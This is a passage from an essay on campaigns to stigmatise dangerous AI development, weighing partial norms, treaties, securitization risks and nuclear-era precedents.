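A campaign that will probably fail can still be worth starting if enough depends on it. If a campaign lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save about 800,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. But this argument also applies to any other strategy that might lower the risk slightly, and a campaign that raised the risk by one in 10,000 would do as much harm. Campaigners therefore need to estimate whether their campaign would raise or lower the risk, by how much, and whether the same people and money could lower it more if used another way.

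Success can also be partial. Robichaud thinks blocking all AI development would be undesirable even if it were possible, and recommends norms against deploying systems that have clear routes to misuse or could escape human control. A stigma against letting an AI system improve itself without human supervision, for example, would restrict companies much less than a stigma against the whole industry, and many of their employees might share the narrower stigma.

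A stigma that nine out of ten companies respected would remove much of the risk if a catastrophe would result from the combined effects of many moderately dangerous systems. But if a single system could cause a catastrophe, the tenth company could still build it. A narrow norm could also make whatever it doesn't cover look acceptable, as the norms against napalm and landmines may have done for cluster munitions.

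Success bias may also make the alternatives to stigma look better than they are. Someone who prefers treaties with inspections will probably think of nuclear arms control, which produced more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements in over 50 years. That record is exceptional, since there are only two such agreements outside the nuclear field. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that governments have been ineffectual at regulating autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. Companies' voluntary promises also have a poor record, since Google and Anthropic both dropped important ones. A campaigner who discounts the successes of stigma but not those of treaties will choose badly between them.

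Stigma may also work better alongside these alternatives than alone. Nuclear restraint combined a norm with inspections, sanctions and alliances, and in Korzekwa's cases disapproval was often strong because it enforced a regulation. Suppliers and bankers have a more concrete reason to leave a company that breaks a safety law to build something frightening than one that is only unpopular for building it.

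The most serious objection to trying anyway is that a failed campaign could leave developers and governments more determined to build dangerous AI. A campaigner who says that superintelligence could destroy humanity is also telling generals that it is extraordinarily powerful, and they may conclude that their country must have it first. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticizes *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for encouraging this reaction. The series mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. According to the critique, once governments treat AI as a matter of national survival, they will barely consider a moratorium or a joint international project.

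Both ways of describing the danger are already common. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined 25 texts and statements from government agencies, technical organisations and the media, and found a tension between treating AI as a national security matter and as a risk to all humanity. Aschenbrenner was not reacting to a failed campaign, though, and governments had many other reasons to want powerful AI.

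Scientists who tried to influence nuclear policy after 1945 suffered for it. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how their new federation had some early success in lobbying for civilian control of atomic energy, but opponents including the FBI soon began to intimidate its members. This happened during a wider hunt for communists, and the scientists had mostly lobbied rather than shamed anyone. The case therefore shows that campaigners can become suspects when international rivalry grows, but not that stigma caused the hostility. Opponents of AI could face milder hostility. A reader of Maas's essay recalled that in 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, included advocates of a ban on killer robots among the people it wanted to call luddites.

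Nobody has measured how often failed campaigns against technologies harden their targets' resistance, so this risk can't be estimated any more precisely than the chance of success. It is still a reason for campaigners to follow Snyder's advice to criticise acts rather than communities, which here would mean condemning specific practices rather than everyone in the industry. Presenting the danger as a threat to every country is also safer, since an American campaign that dwells on Chinese AI gives both governments a reason to speed up development.

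If Sears was right about the great powers, campaigners should also care less about how many governments support them and more about whether American and Chinese experts agree. Korzekwa thinks scientists can spread norms between countries because they belong to the same professional communities. If leading researchers in both countries defended a norm, either government would find it harder to dismiss as foreign pressure, although either could still overrule the researchers.

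Robichaud advises campaigners not to despair if the first rules are weak, because nuclear controls grew stronger after shocks such as India's test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. This strengthening took about three decades. People who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot count on having that much time, and would need stronger rules ready before the first shock.
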